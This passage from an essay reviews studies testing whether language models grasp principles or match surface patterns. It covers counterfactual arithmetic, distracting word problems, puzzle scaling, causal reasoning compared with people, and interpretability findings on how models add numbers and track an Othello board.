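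Ruling out the table does not show that the model understands. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, had no table of conversations either. It looked for key words such as "father" and turned the user's own sentences into questions, using about 200 lines of code, and people still confided in it. Searle's room computes its answers too. Block describes a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in the philosopher's body, and thinks it would imitate the philosopher without doing philosophy. People who think that a perfect simulation of a brain would have a mind will disagree. Avoiding the table counts for more on Wilkenfeld's account, where understanding means generating a lot from a little, but the compact store must also be accurate and useful. Block suggests that intelligence needs richer processing, perhaps using abstract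 principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he cannot say much more about what this involves.

### Which of these arguments a test could bear on

Bender and Koller's argument is the most open to behavioural testing, because they predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. Their claim becomes less plausible each time a text-only model handles a problem that seems to require knowledge of the world, but a kind of failure that persisted would support it.

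Researchers can also test the disagreements about causes and uncertainty, as long as critics accept the results. These tests can check more than whether answers are correct. Keyon Vafa argues that models lack a stable picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99% of the time. But the map they reconstructed from its routes contained invented roads and diagonal journeys across the grid. A coherent map would have been good evidence against Vafa's view, at least for this model.

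Behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model's words refer, because Luke and the ants produce the same sentence. The answer depends on where the words came from and whether the model belongs to the community that uses them. Behaviour bears on membership only indirectly, for example if it gives evidence of intentions.

Tests also can't refute Block's conclusion that sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, because his imaginary machine passes them all. A long conversation on unexpected subjects shows that a real system isn't that machine. Someone who accepts Block's argument can then learn more by examining how the system works.

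Searle assumes that the room's replies are perfect, so a better reply from a real system can't count against his argument. Finding a procedure inside a computer wouldn't count against it either, because even the most general and elegant procedure would still be a program. The argument also gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at any task, so a critic who relies on it can accept the unit distance proof, and anything models prove later, without changing their mind.

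## Tests that keep the principle and change the surface

Many researchers have tested language models by taking a problem that a model solves, changing the names, numbers or setting while keeping the relations that determine the answer, and seeing whether the model does worse. These tests are meant to distinguish knowing a method from memorising an answer. Someone who knows how to carry can add 36 and 59 whether the numbers stand for apples, euros or days, but someone who has only memorised the answer to a question about apples may be stuck when the apples become pears.

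A model that does worse on the new version may be relying on remembered cases, but there are other possible reasons. The new version may be harder, as 3,658 + 5,987 is harder than 36 + 59 although the carrying rule is the same. Its wording may be unclear. People may do worse on it too, as the students in Florida did when Wason's card problem was about letters and numbers instead of drinking. A drop in a model's score therefore means little until someone has given both versions to people.

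The training data may also have contained the original questions with their answers. The model will then do unusually well on the originals, and the drop on the changed versions shows how much its memory was helping. Comparing models with people can reveal this. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one. People did better on the 2025 competition, so it was probably not harder, and the models may have trained on the older questions.

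A model's score on the new version can matter more than the size of the drop. A model that falls from 95% to 80% still solves most of the new problems, which it is unlikely to have memorised. But a steady score doesn't prove that a model has learned the principle, because its training data may have included the new version too.

### Carrying at nine

In ordinary addition, we carry when a column reaches ten. In base nine, which has no digit 9, we carry when it reaches nine. To add 36 and 58 in base nine, we first add 6 and 8, which makes one nine with 5 left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 makes exactly one nine, so we write 10, and the answer is 105. Anyone who understands why carrying works can do this with a little care.

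Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave two-digit sums in several bases to four models, including GPT-4. When GPT-4 answered straight away, it got every sum right in base ten and 23.4% right in base nine. When told to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. To check that it knew what base nine was, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one, and it was right 90% of the time.

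They did the same with 11 kinds of task in all. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of them when it worked step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Usual | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Base ten | Base nine | 98% | 39% |
| Say what a short program will output | Positions in a list start at 0 | Positions start at 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Say whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% |
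| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Normal rules | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess question, so GPT-4 had almost no ability to judge openings from the changed position.

Some of the changed versions are harder. For example, answers in base nine have more digits on average than answers in base ten, as when 36 + 58 makes 105 instead of 94. But this extra difficulty doesn't easily explain why GPT-4, without working step by step, got 82.3% of the sums right in base eight and 23.4% in base nine. Carrying at eight is no easier than carrying at nine. Programmers often use base eight and base sixteen, so the training data probably contained more examples of them than of base nine. Someone who knew the general rule should find eight and nine about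 equally easy, so this comparison does separate a principle from a pattern.

Still, GPT-4 was not simply reciting answers, since it got 88.4% of new base-nine sums right after 16 worked examples. Adults who learned to add in base ten might also want a few examples to feel sure. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, but they expected that people with enough time would do as well on the changed versions. That is plausible for sums, but less so for another of their tasks, naming a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key, since musicians often recall the tune in its usual key first and then shift it. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

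These results are for models from early 2023. Some models have since settled open problems in mathematics, so it would be very surprising if current models still got most two-digit sums in base nine wrong.

### Smaller kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school-level word problems that developers have often used to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with gaps for the names and numbers, made 50 new versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%.

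Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. They wrote that the scores of a schoolchild who really understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but they did not test any schoolchildren. The strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o got 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions, and OpenAI's o1-mini improved from 93.0% to 94.5%.

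Other researchers have since cast doubt on many of the drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those eight changes. For five of the eight models, the change stopped being significant when the researchers laid out the worked examples in the prompt in any of four other ways. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that three other open models lost an average of 1.4 points on the new versions when they wrote out their steps and 4.3 when they didn't. Changing the names and numbers in these problems therefore shows which models are weak at school arithmetic, but gives very little evidence about whether the strong ones have learned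 its principles.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' other test, which added a remark that makes no difference to the answer, had a much larger effect. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Some models failed even when the prompt contained eight worked solutions to the same problem without the remark.

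The remark doesn't make the arithmetic harder, so this is better evidence that the models relied on a pattern, perhaps subtracting any number that follows "but". The wording is a more serious worry, because people usually mention things that matter, and a listener might take the mention of small kiwis to mean that they don't count. Morosi and colleagues faulted models for the opposite, reading "if" too literally where people infer more than a speaker strictly says.

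Some of the problems are also fairer than others. In one, somebody buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but a sensible person might leave out the donated food, as the models did, and say $39. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and said $261.90, which is hard to justify on any reading. The study didn't test people on these problems, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistakes.

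Newer models seem harder to distract, at least in simpler cases. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model is told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird, and something irrelevant, such as that whales swim. Newer and larger models mostly still concluded that Tweety flies. On a version with an irrelevant fact about Tweety, two smaller models got about 75%. These problems are easier than the one about kiwis because they contain no spare number that a model could subtract.

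### A shuffled alphabet

If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people say ijkm, because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that a language model matched or beat people on analogies, including many that used strings of letters.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models did well because they had trained on so much text about the ordinary alphabet. According to Science News, they gave people and models the same kind of problem using alphabets with some letters moved. In one, b and u trade places, so b follows t. If cdef becomes cdeg in this alphabet, then qrst becomes qrsb. Lewis and Mitchell also used symbols in place of letters. People did well on both the ordinary and the changed versions, while every GPT model they tested did worse on the changed ones.

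Unlike the tests with base nine and the kiwis, this one has a human baseline, so we know that people could handle the new alphabets. We can reasonably conclude that people had a principle, "take the next letter in whatever order applies", that the GPT models of the time had only for the usual order. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that finding the next letter in a strange alphabet also takes accurate counting, which models were bad at, and that a model that could write and run its own code solved such problems. If they are right, the models understood the analogy but failed at counting, which people find trivial. Lewis and Mitchell published before the first reasoning models came out, and the results may be quite different now.

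### Towers of disks

Researchers can also keep the principle and change the size of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The same rule solves every size. The solver moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the others on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

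*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others, about swapping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. On small puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

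*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author thanks the AI model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", objects to how Shojaee and colleagues measured success. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is fewer than two per move. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible, because under their rules a boat that holds three can take at most five pairs of people across. The comment's author thinks some models stopped early because they detected that the full answer would not fit. Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed for this when they treated shorter working as a sign of giving up.

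The number of moves is also a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes. Suppose a solver knows the rule for the tower perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong. It will solve seven disks 88% of the time and ten disks 36% of the time, but it will almost never solve thirteen disks, which take 8,191 moves, even though it still knows the rule. A person writing out 8,191 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, though the researchers did not test this. A better test would ask for a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, which is the kind of answer the comment recommends.

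Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Kambhampati thinks the Apple researchers found a real limit on how far a model can follow a series of steps, which he calls the inference horizon. He thinks newer models can follow more steps but haven't necessarily learned the general procedure. Tal Linzen, whose lab at New York University published similar results, said he wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, whatever we call it.

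The collapse shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of moves. It doesn't show that they lacked the rule, since someone who has the rule but sometimes slips would also fail on long puzzles. Likewise, the success of newer models on long puzzles doesn't show that they have it.

### Coloured grids

In 2019 François Chollet published ARC, a collection of the coloured-grid puzzles that Beckmann and Queloz use to illustrate a fluid grasp of principles. The solver has to find the rule behind a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones should be of little use. Early language models did badly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of a private set of puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC's organisers have since made harder collections.

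A solver can also get a puzzle right with the wrong rule. Suppose the largest shape stays and the others disappear in every example, and the largest shape always happens to be blue. Someone who concludes that blue shapes stay will still fill in the new grid correctly if its largest shape is blue. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on a set of visual puzzles like this, but partly by using what the group called surface-level "shortcuts". Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise you can't trust the system when nobody can check the answer.

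The Santa Fe finding bears on the distinction between principle and pattern because it concerns the rule behind the answer. A high score on the puzzles bears on it only if they include cases where the shortcut and the intended rule produce different grids. Such cases serve the same purpose as the question about the hose in Grimm's example of wet streets and roofs.

### Soup on the table

Many of these tests rest on an assumption about what people would do. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems about everyday cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". Soup that is not on the stove gets colder, but people often choose "warmer". They do well when the soup is on the stove. They also do well when they are told that Ali turns on the stove and the soup gets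 colder, and have to fill in where the soup is. Someone who used a general understanding of stoves and soup should find these versions about equally easy.

The researchers wrote 433 such problems of 11 kinds, some about spills and breakages and others about where things are when someone turns around. Each person answered 55 of them. People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and small differences between the problems had a large effect:

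| Kind of problem | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| An action changes the state of an object | 92% |
| An action leaves the state of an object unchanged | 79% |
| An action moves an object | 88% |
| An action does not move an object | 70% |
| "In front of", "left of" and so on, with a distant place | 75% |
| The same, with a nearby object | 67% |
| "North of", "east of" and so on, with a distant place | 64% |
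| The same, with a nearby object | 58% |

If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, yet people made more mistakes when the question was about a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where we seldom use compass directions, while a city makes them think of a map.

The kinds of problem that were harder for people were also harder for models. Across the 11 kinds, each in two formats, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, preferred the right answer. The researchers found that this was not only because some word sequences are more common than others. Gemma 4 12B got only 61% of the problems right, but some models, including a larger one in the same family, did about as well as people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2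 got 87%, but the problems they got wrong were less similar to the ones people got wrong.

In another set of problems, only the name of an object changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% said the same when the coffee was replaced with stew. The wording may be partly responsible, as with the kiwis. People expect a story to mention the stove for a reason, so they may suppose that Ali is about to heat the stew. But the stove is just as irrelevant to the coffee, so what people know about coffee and stew must also have affected their answers.

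### The same mistakes twice

Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether these people had the right principles but were not paying attention. They gave the problems to a second group and, later in the session, repeated the ones each person had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were nearly four times higher if the first answer was wrong, which is more repetition than careless guessing would produce. People also had to explain their answers in writing, and some defended wrong ones.

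But repeating a mistake doesn't prove that someone lacks the principle. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that a person who thinks the painting has moved to the south can see the error on reflection. Someone might have the principle and regularly fail to apply it to paintings, as participants in Lupyan's earlier work did with the rule for even numbers.

Researchers can switch off parts of a model to see what produces these errors, which they can't easily do with a person's brain. Studdiford and Lupyan looked at a model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is working on. They ran the model on one problem and replaced the output of a single head with its output on a slightly different problem. The second problem either changed the painting to a mountain, which should not change the answer, or changed "north" to "south", which should. They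 called a head content-sensitive if its effect on the answer depended more on the object, and abstraction-sensitive if it depended more on the relation.

They found both kinds of head. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the models' answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads made less difference than switching off the same number of heads at random. The result held across 15 open models, and also when only the name of an object changed.

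Part of this result is almost inevitable, because people answered differently about coffee and stew, and a head that responds to both in the same way can't help a model do that. It is more informative that accuracy also fell further when the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads. If those heads only caused errors, accuracy should have risen. Knowledge about particular things therefore seems to help these models reach right answers as well as wrong ones, and Studdiford and Lupyan think the same is true of people. They argue that matching patterns suits everyday problems better than a general theory that leaves out the details of a situation, because those details usually matter. But the experiment on heads tested only models, and people could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

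### When the best models are less like people

The most accurate models pose a problem for this account because they resemble people less. If content-sensitive heads make a model resemble people, these models may rely less on content and more on general principles. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the heads of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so they can't rule this out. They think a simpler explanation is that better training has taught these models which abstraction fits the task, without making their representations more abstract overall.

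Another of their results gives this some support. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on the problems that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem. It may have run into the same difficulties as people and worked past them, which would make it more like a careful person than a different kind of reasoner. The longer chains of thought also make the comparison with people less even, because people answering an online survey had little reason to write at length.

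Critics can no longer treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that a system only matches patterns, because, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, the same standard would imply that people don't reason when they solve problems about soup. Defenders of the models can't rely on their similarity to people either, since much of it consists of shared mistakes. Either better principles or better patterns could produce the gap between 71% and 90%. To find out which, one would look at the 10% of problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. If it missed them when the object changed from coffee to stew, it would still be depending on content, only less often. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the object, it would look more like someone who knows the principle and occasionally makes a mistake.

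### Which things are "wudsy"

In another kind of experiment, people and models learn a new rule, so researchers know the rule and can check whether they learned it. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task that psychologists had already given to people. Participants see a few objects of different colours, shapes and sizes, guess which are "wudsy", and find out whether they were right. After enough rounds, they may work out that the wudsy objects are the blue ones, or the ones with the same shape as the yellow object. The models did the same task with the objects described in words, such as "medium blue circle".

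The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that in the last quarter of the trials, on rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", people were right 93.2% of the time, GPT-4 90.8% and the much smaller Gemma-7B 96.9%. All the models did worse on rules about relations between objects, such as whether an object has the same shape as the yellow one. These scores show that the models were good at the task, but not how they did it.

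The researchers then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before sorting the objects. On the simpler rules, it followed its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its rule was exactly equivalent to the real one in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for a computer model that builds rules out of logical parts. GPT-4 tended to join many conditions with "and" and "or". For example, "the same shape as the yellow object" could be written as "a square if the yellow object is a square, or a circle if it is a circle, or a triangle if it is a triangle". This sorts every square, circle and triangle correctly but gives no answer for a star, much as Aristotle's person with three separate proofs about triangles has no proof for triangles in general.

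This experiment separates a principle from something that merely agrees with it on the cases at hand, but it doesn't clearly separate people from models, because it is less certain which rules people had in mind. When the researchers trained Gemma-7B further on some of people's answers, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to lists it had not trained on, more than the computer model that uses logical parts. Loo and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a new account of how people form logical concepts. But some of Gemma's similarity to people came from training it to imitate them.

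### Who is better at chess

A test can also change the question while keeping the facts the same. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by how well they play chess. They taught only comparisons between neighbours, always naming the two people in the same order, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", each labelled true or false. Then they asked about every pair in both orders. If you know that Lincoln is better than Einstein, you can work out that Einstein is worse than Lincoln. If you also know that Einstein is better than Kennedy, you can work out that Lincoln is better than Kennedy.

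Some models learned the comparisons through further training of their weights. They got every taught comparison right, but did no better than chance on the same comparisons with the names reversed. Overall they were right 79% of the time when the ranking fit what one might expect, with Einstein above Elvis Presley, and 73% when Presley ranked above Einstein. People were right 90% and 86% of the time, excluding the 18 of 72 who had not learned the comparisons well enough.

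The models and the people did about equally well on what they had learned but differed on what followed from it, so the results distinguish two ways of storing the same facts. People also differed from one another. Of the 54 who remained, 37 said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test. They got almost everything right and took about as long on new pairs as on pairs they had studied. The others seem to have remembered the comparisons one by one. They were slower on many of the new questions and got more of them wrong, especially when they had to combine two or more comparisons.

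The models did better when the researchers put the comparisons in the prompt instead of training the weights on them, but only about as well as the people who had no ranking in mind. The models did not make a ranking themselves, and they matched the people who had one only when the prompt included it. These were open models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may make a ranking unprompted. Nobody had told the people to make a ranking either, and about a third of them said they had not relied on one.

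## What happens inside a language model when it answers

Han and McClelland could ask people whether they had a ranking in mind. If you ask a model, you get more text, which may or may not be true of the model. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record every number it calculates as it answers, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

For each token, every layer of the network calculates a long list of numbers called activations. The network's weights are the same for every question, but its activations depend on the text. Researchers often read the activations with a probe, a small program they train to predict one fact about the text from these numbers. If a probe can predict whether a sum needs a carry, the activations contain that information.

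When a model answers, it may not use the information that researchers find in its activations. They therefore also change the activations and check whether the answer changes as they expect, as Studdiford and Lupyan did when they switched off attention heads.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Doctors have done something similar to people, though much less precisely. In 2012, a Stanford team passed a weak current through a face-sensitive area of a patient's brain, and the patient said that the doctor's face had changed.

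In a more ambitious study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's activity using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active on any one text. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a particular question, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

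The researchers estimate that this method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. Their examples can therefore show that the model sometimes works in a certain way, but not how often.

### Two steps to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In their diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This suggests that the model wasn't only recalling a similar sentence it had memorised.

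When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California ones, which they had found by asking about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer. The model was combining two stored facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

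The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The model was using a shortcut and a two-step inference at the same time, so we can't classify its answer as only one or the other. In Logan's theory, people also run two routes at once, but they use whichever finishes first, whereas both of the model's routes contributed to the same answer. Nobody has done the Texas-to-California swap in a person's brain, so the evidence about people comes from their response times and what they report.

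The same study found evidence that a model trained to predict the next word can plan further ahead. The model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to write the second. Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers put in features for "green" instead, it usually wrote a different line that led up to "green". In 25 other poems, this kind of swap produced the substituted word 70% of the time. People also prepare words in advance, as we know from slips of the tongue such as "a leading list" for "a reading list".

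### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from how a person might, using two routes at once. One route estimates the answer, as features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

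This method doesn't involve carrying a 1. It works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer, since numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. It also relies on memory, because the model, like most adults, has stored the table of one-digit sums.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the same sum in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before, so the model had described a correct way to add but not the one it used. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learns to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusts its weights until the answers come out right.

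People also misreport how they reach decisions. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers tended to pick the one on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. It is harder to say whether people are this wrong about mental arithmetic, and Ashkenazi and Najjar had to rely on what their students reported. A student who says they carried the 1 has at least been taught to carry and can do it on paper.

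The feature for 6 + 9 had many uses besides sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 was due to last about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so the year had to end in 5, and the model wrote 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. A model that had memorised only the answers to written sums could not reuse them in this way. Someone who knows that 6 + 9 is 15 can also use it anywhere, although Gick and Holyoak's students show how easily people fail to apply what they know.

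### A network that learned an exact method

Researchers have worked out almost completely how one tiny network does arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the network that Beckmann and Queloz use as their example of principled understanding. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112, and totals start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

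The network's method is like turning a wheel with the 113 numbers marked around it. The wheel turns forward by the first number and then by the second. To check a possible answer, the wheel turns back by that amount, and if the answer is right, it ends where it started. The network computes these turns with sines and cosines, and scores each possible answer by the cosine of the wheel's final angle, which is 1 at the starting position.

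A single wheel that goes round once in 113 steps barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next number along, which scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five wheels that turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Without the five wheels, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything that ran at other speeds, it did slightly better than before. Nobody had programmed the method, and it counts as a principle because it covers every sum of this kind.

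After the network had memorised its training sums, the wheel method grew slowly for thousands of rounds while answers to new sums stayed poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that training penalised large weights and the general wheel method needs less weight to give equally confident answers, so it eventually replaced the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network never switched to the wheel method.

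Children mostly learn sums in the opposite order, first by counting and later by remembering the answers. On Carey's account, though, they learn the number words by rote first, as this network learned its sums.

### Many narrow rules

General language models learn much more than one kind of sum, and their arithmetic looks messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models, including the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and looked for the neurons (the network's basic units) that mattered most to the answer.

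In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic with any one operation. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when a number was even or fell within some range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each made the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they made it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

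They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Removing neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number for rules that did not apply. The bag of rules also explains some mistakes. When the model got a problem wrong, many rules applied to it, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

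There are about 500,000 additions with answers up to 1,000, but the researchers found only about 3,200 neurons important for addition, so the model has not memorised each sum. It has not learned the carrying rule either. If critics use "recombining" to mean combining many small stored rules, this is good evidence that they are right about arithmetic in these models, though the rules still produce answers that the model never stored.

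The two-route method in Claude 3.5 Haiku is made of similar parts, such as "near 92" and "ends in 5", which together work for most two-digit sums. The difference between a bag of rules and a method therefore depends on how well the rules together cover the cases. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided over this. Some have found wheel-like representations of numbers in mid-sized language models, or components that specialise in passing on carries, while others see only rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues add that they sorted neurons into types that people would recognise, and that Llama 3 handles numbers such as 226 as a single token. A model that took in one digit at a time might learn something closer to carrying.

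People too use narrow rules alongside their general method. Krueger and Hallford reported in 1984 that people reject a wrong sum faster when it is odd but should be even, or the reverse. This mismatch would not help someone who finished the addition before looking at the proposed answer.

### Carries that are almost 1

Even when a model has something like a carry, it may not be a clean 0 or 1. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model, add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each column before it writes the columns to the right.

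In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and units add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations follow this running value, and that the model seems to estimate it with some error and then round it down. An estimate of 1.45 would still give the right carry, but if the true value were 1.01, an error of the same size would turn the carry from 1 into 0 and make the hundreds digit wrong by one. As this would predict, the model's mistakes clustered where the value was close to a whole number. When the model wrote the wrong digit, the researchers could often still read the right one from its activations, and they could use this to correct many of its mistakes.

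This resembles the distinction between having a rule and applying it, which psychologists have argued about for decades. The model's activity contained the right answer, but its written answer was wrong. People make mistakes with carries too, as the Jerusalem students did, but we don't know whether they ever have a carry of "nearly 1" in mind.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe may not show that the model uses it to answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read arithmetic carries from the activations of a model called Olmo 3. Dalton then tried several ways of changing a carry from 0 to 1, but none reliably made the model write the digit that should follow. The most successful method gave the expected answer in 8 of 64 test problems. The information may be spread more widely in the model than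 these methods account for, or the model may not use it to write the answer.

### Following a game without seeing the board

Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A square can change colour many times, so working out what the board looks like from a list of moves requires tracking all the changes.

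In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, written as squares such as "A4". They generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

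Li and co-authors found signs of the board in the network's activations, but simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a disc's label changes with every move even if its colour doesn't. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing each square's most common state.

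*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether a probe could do well just by knowing who played on each square, by comparing the results with a board on which discs never change colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that board's score and a perfect score, so the network must keep track of most of the colour changes.

The network also uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. When Nanda and co-authors edited the activations so that one disc changed sides, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Measured against that board, its list of legal moves contained 0.10 mistakes on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

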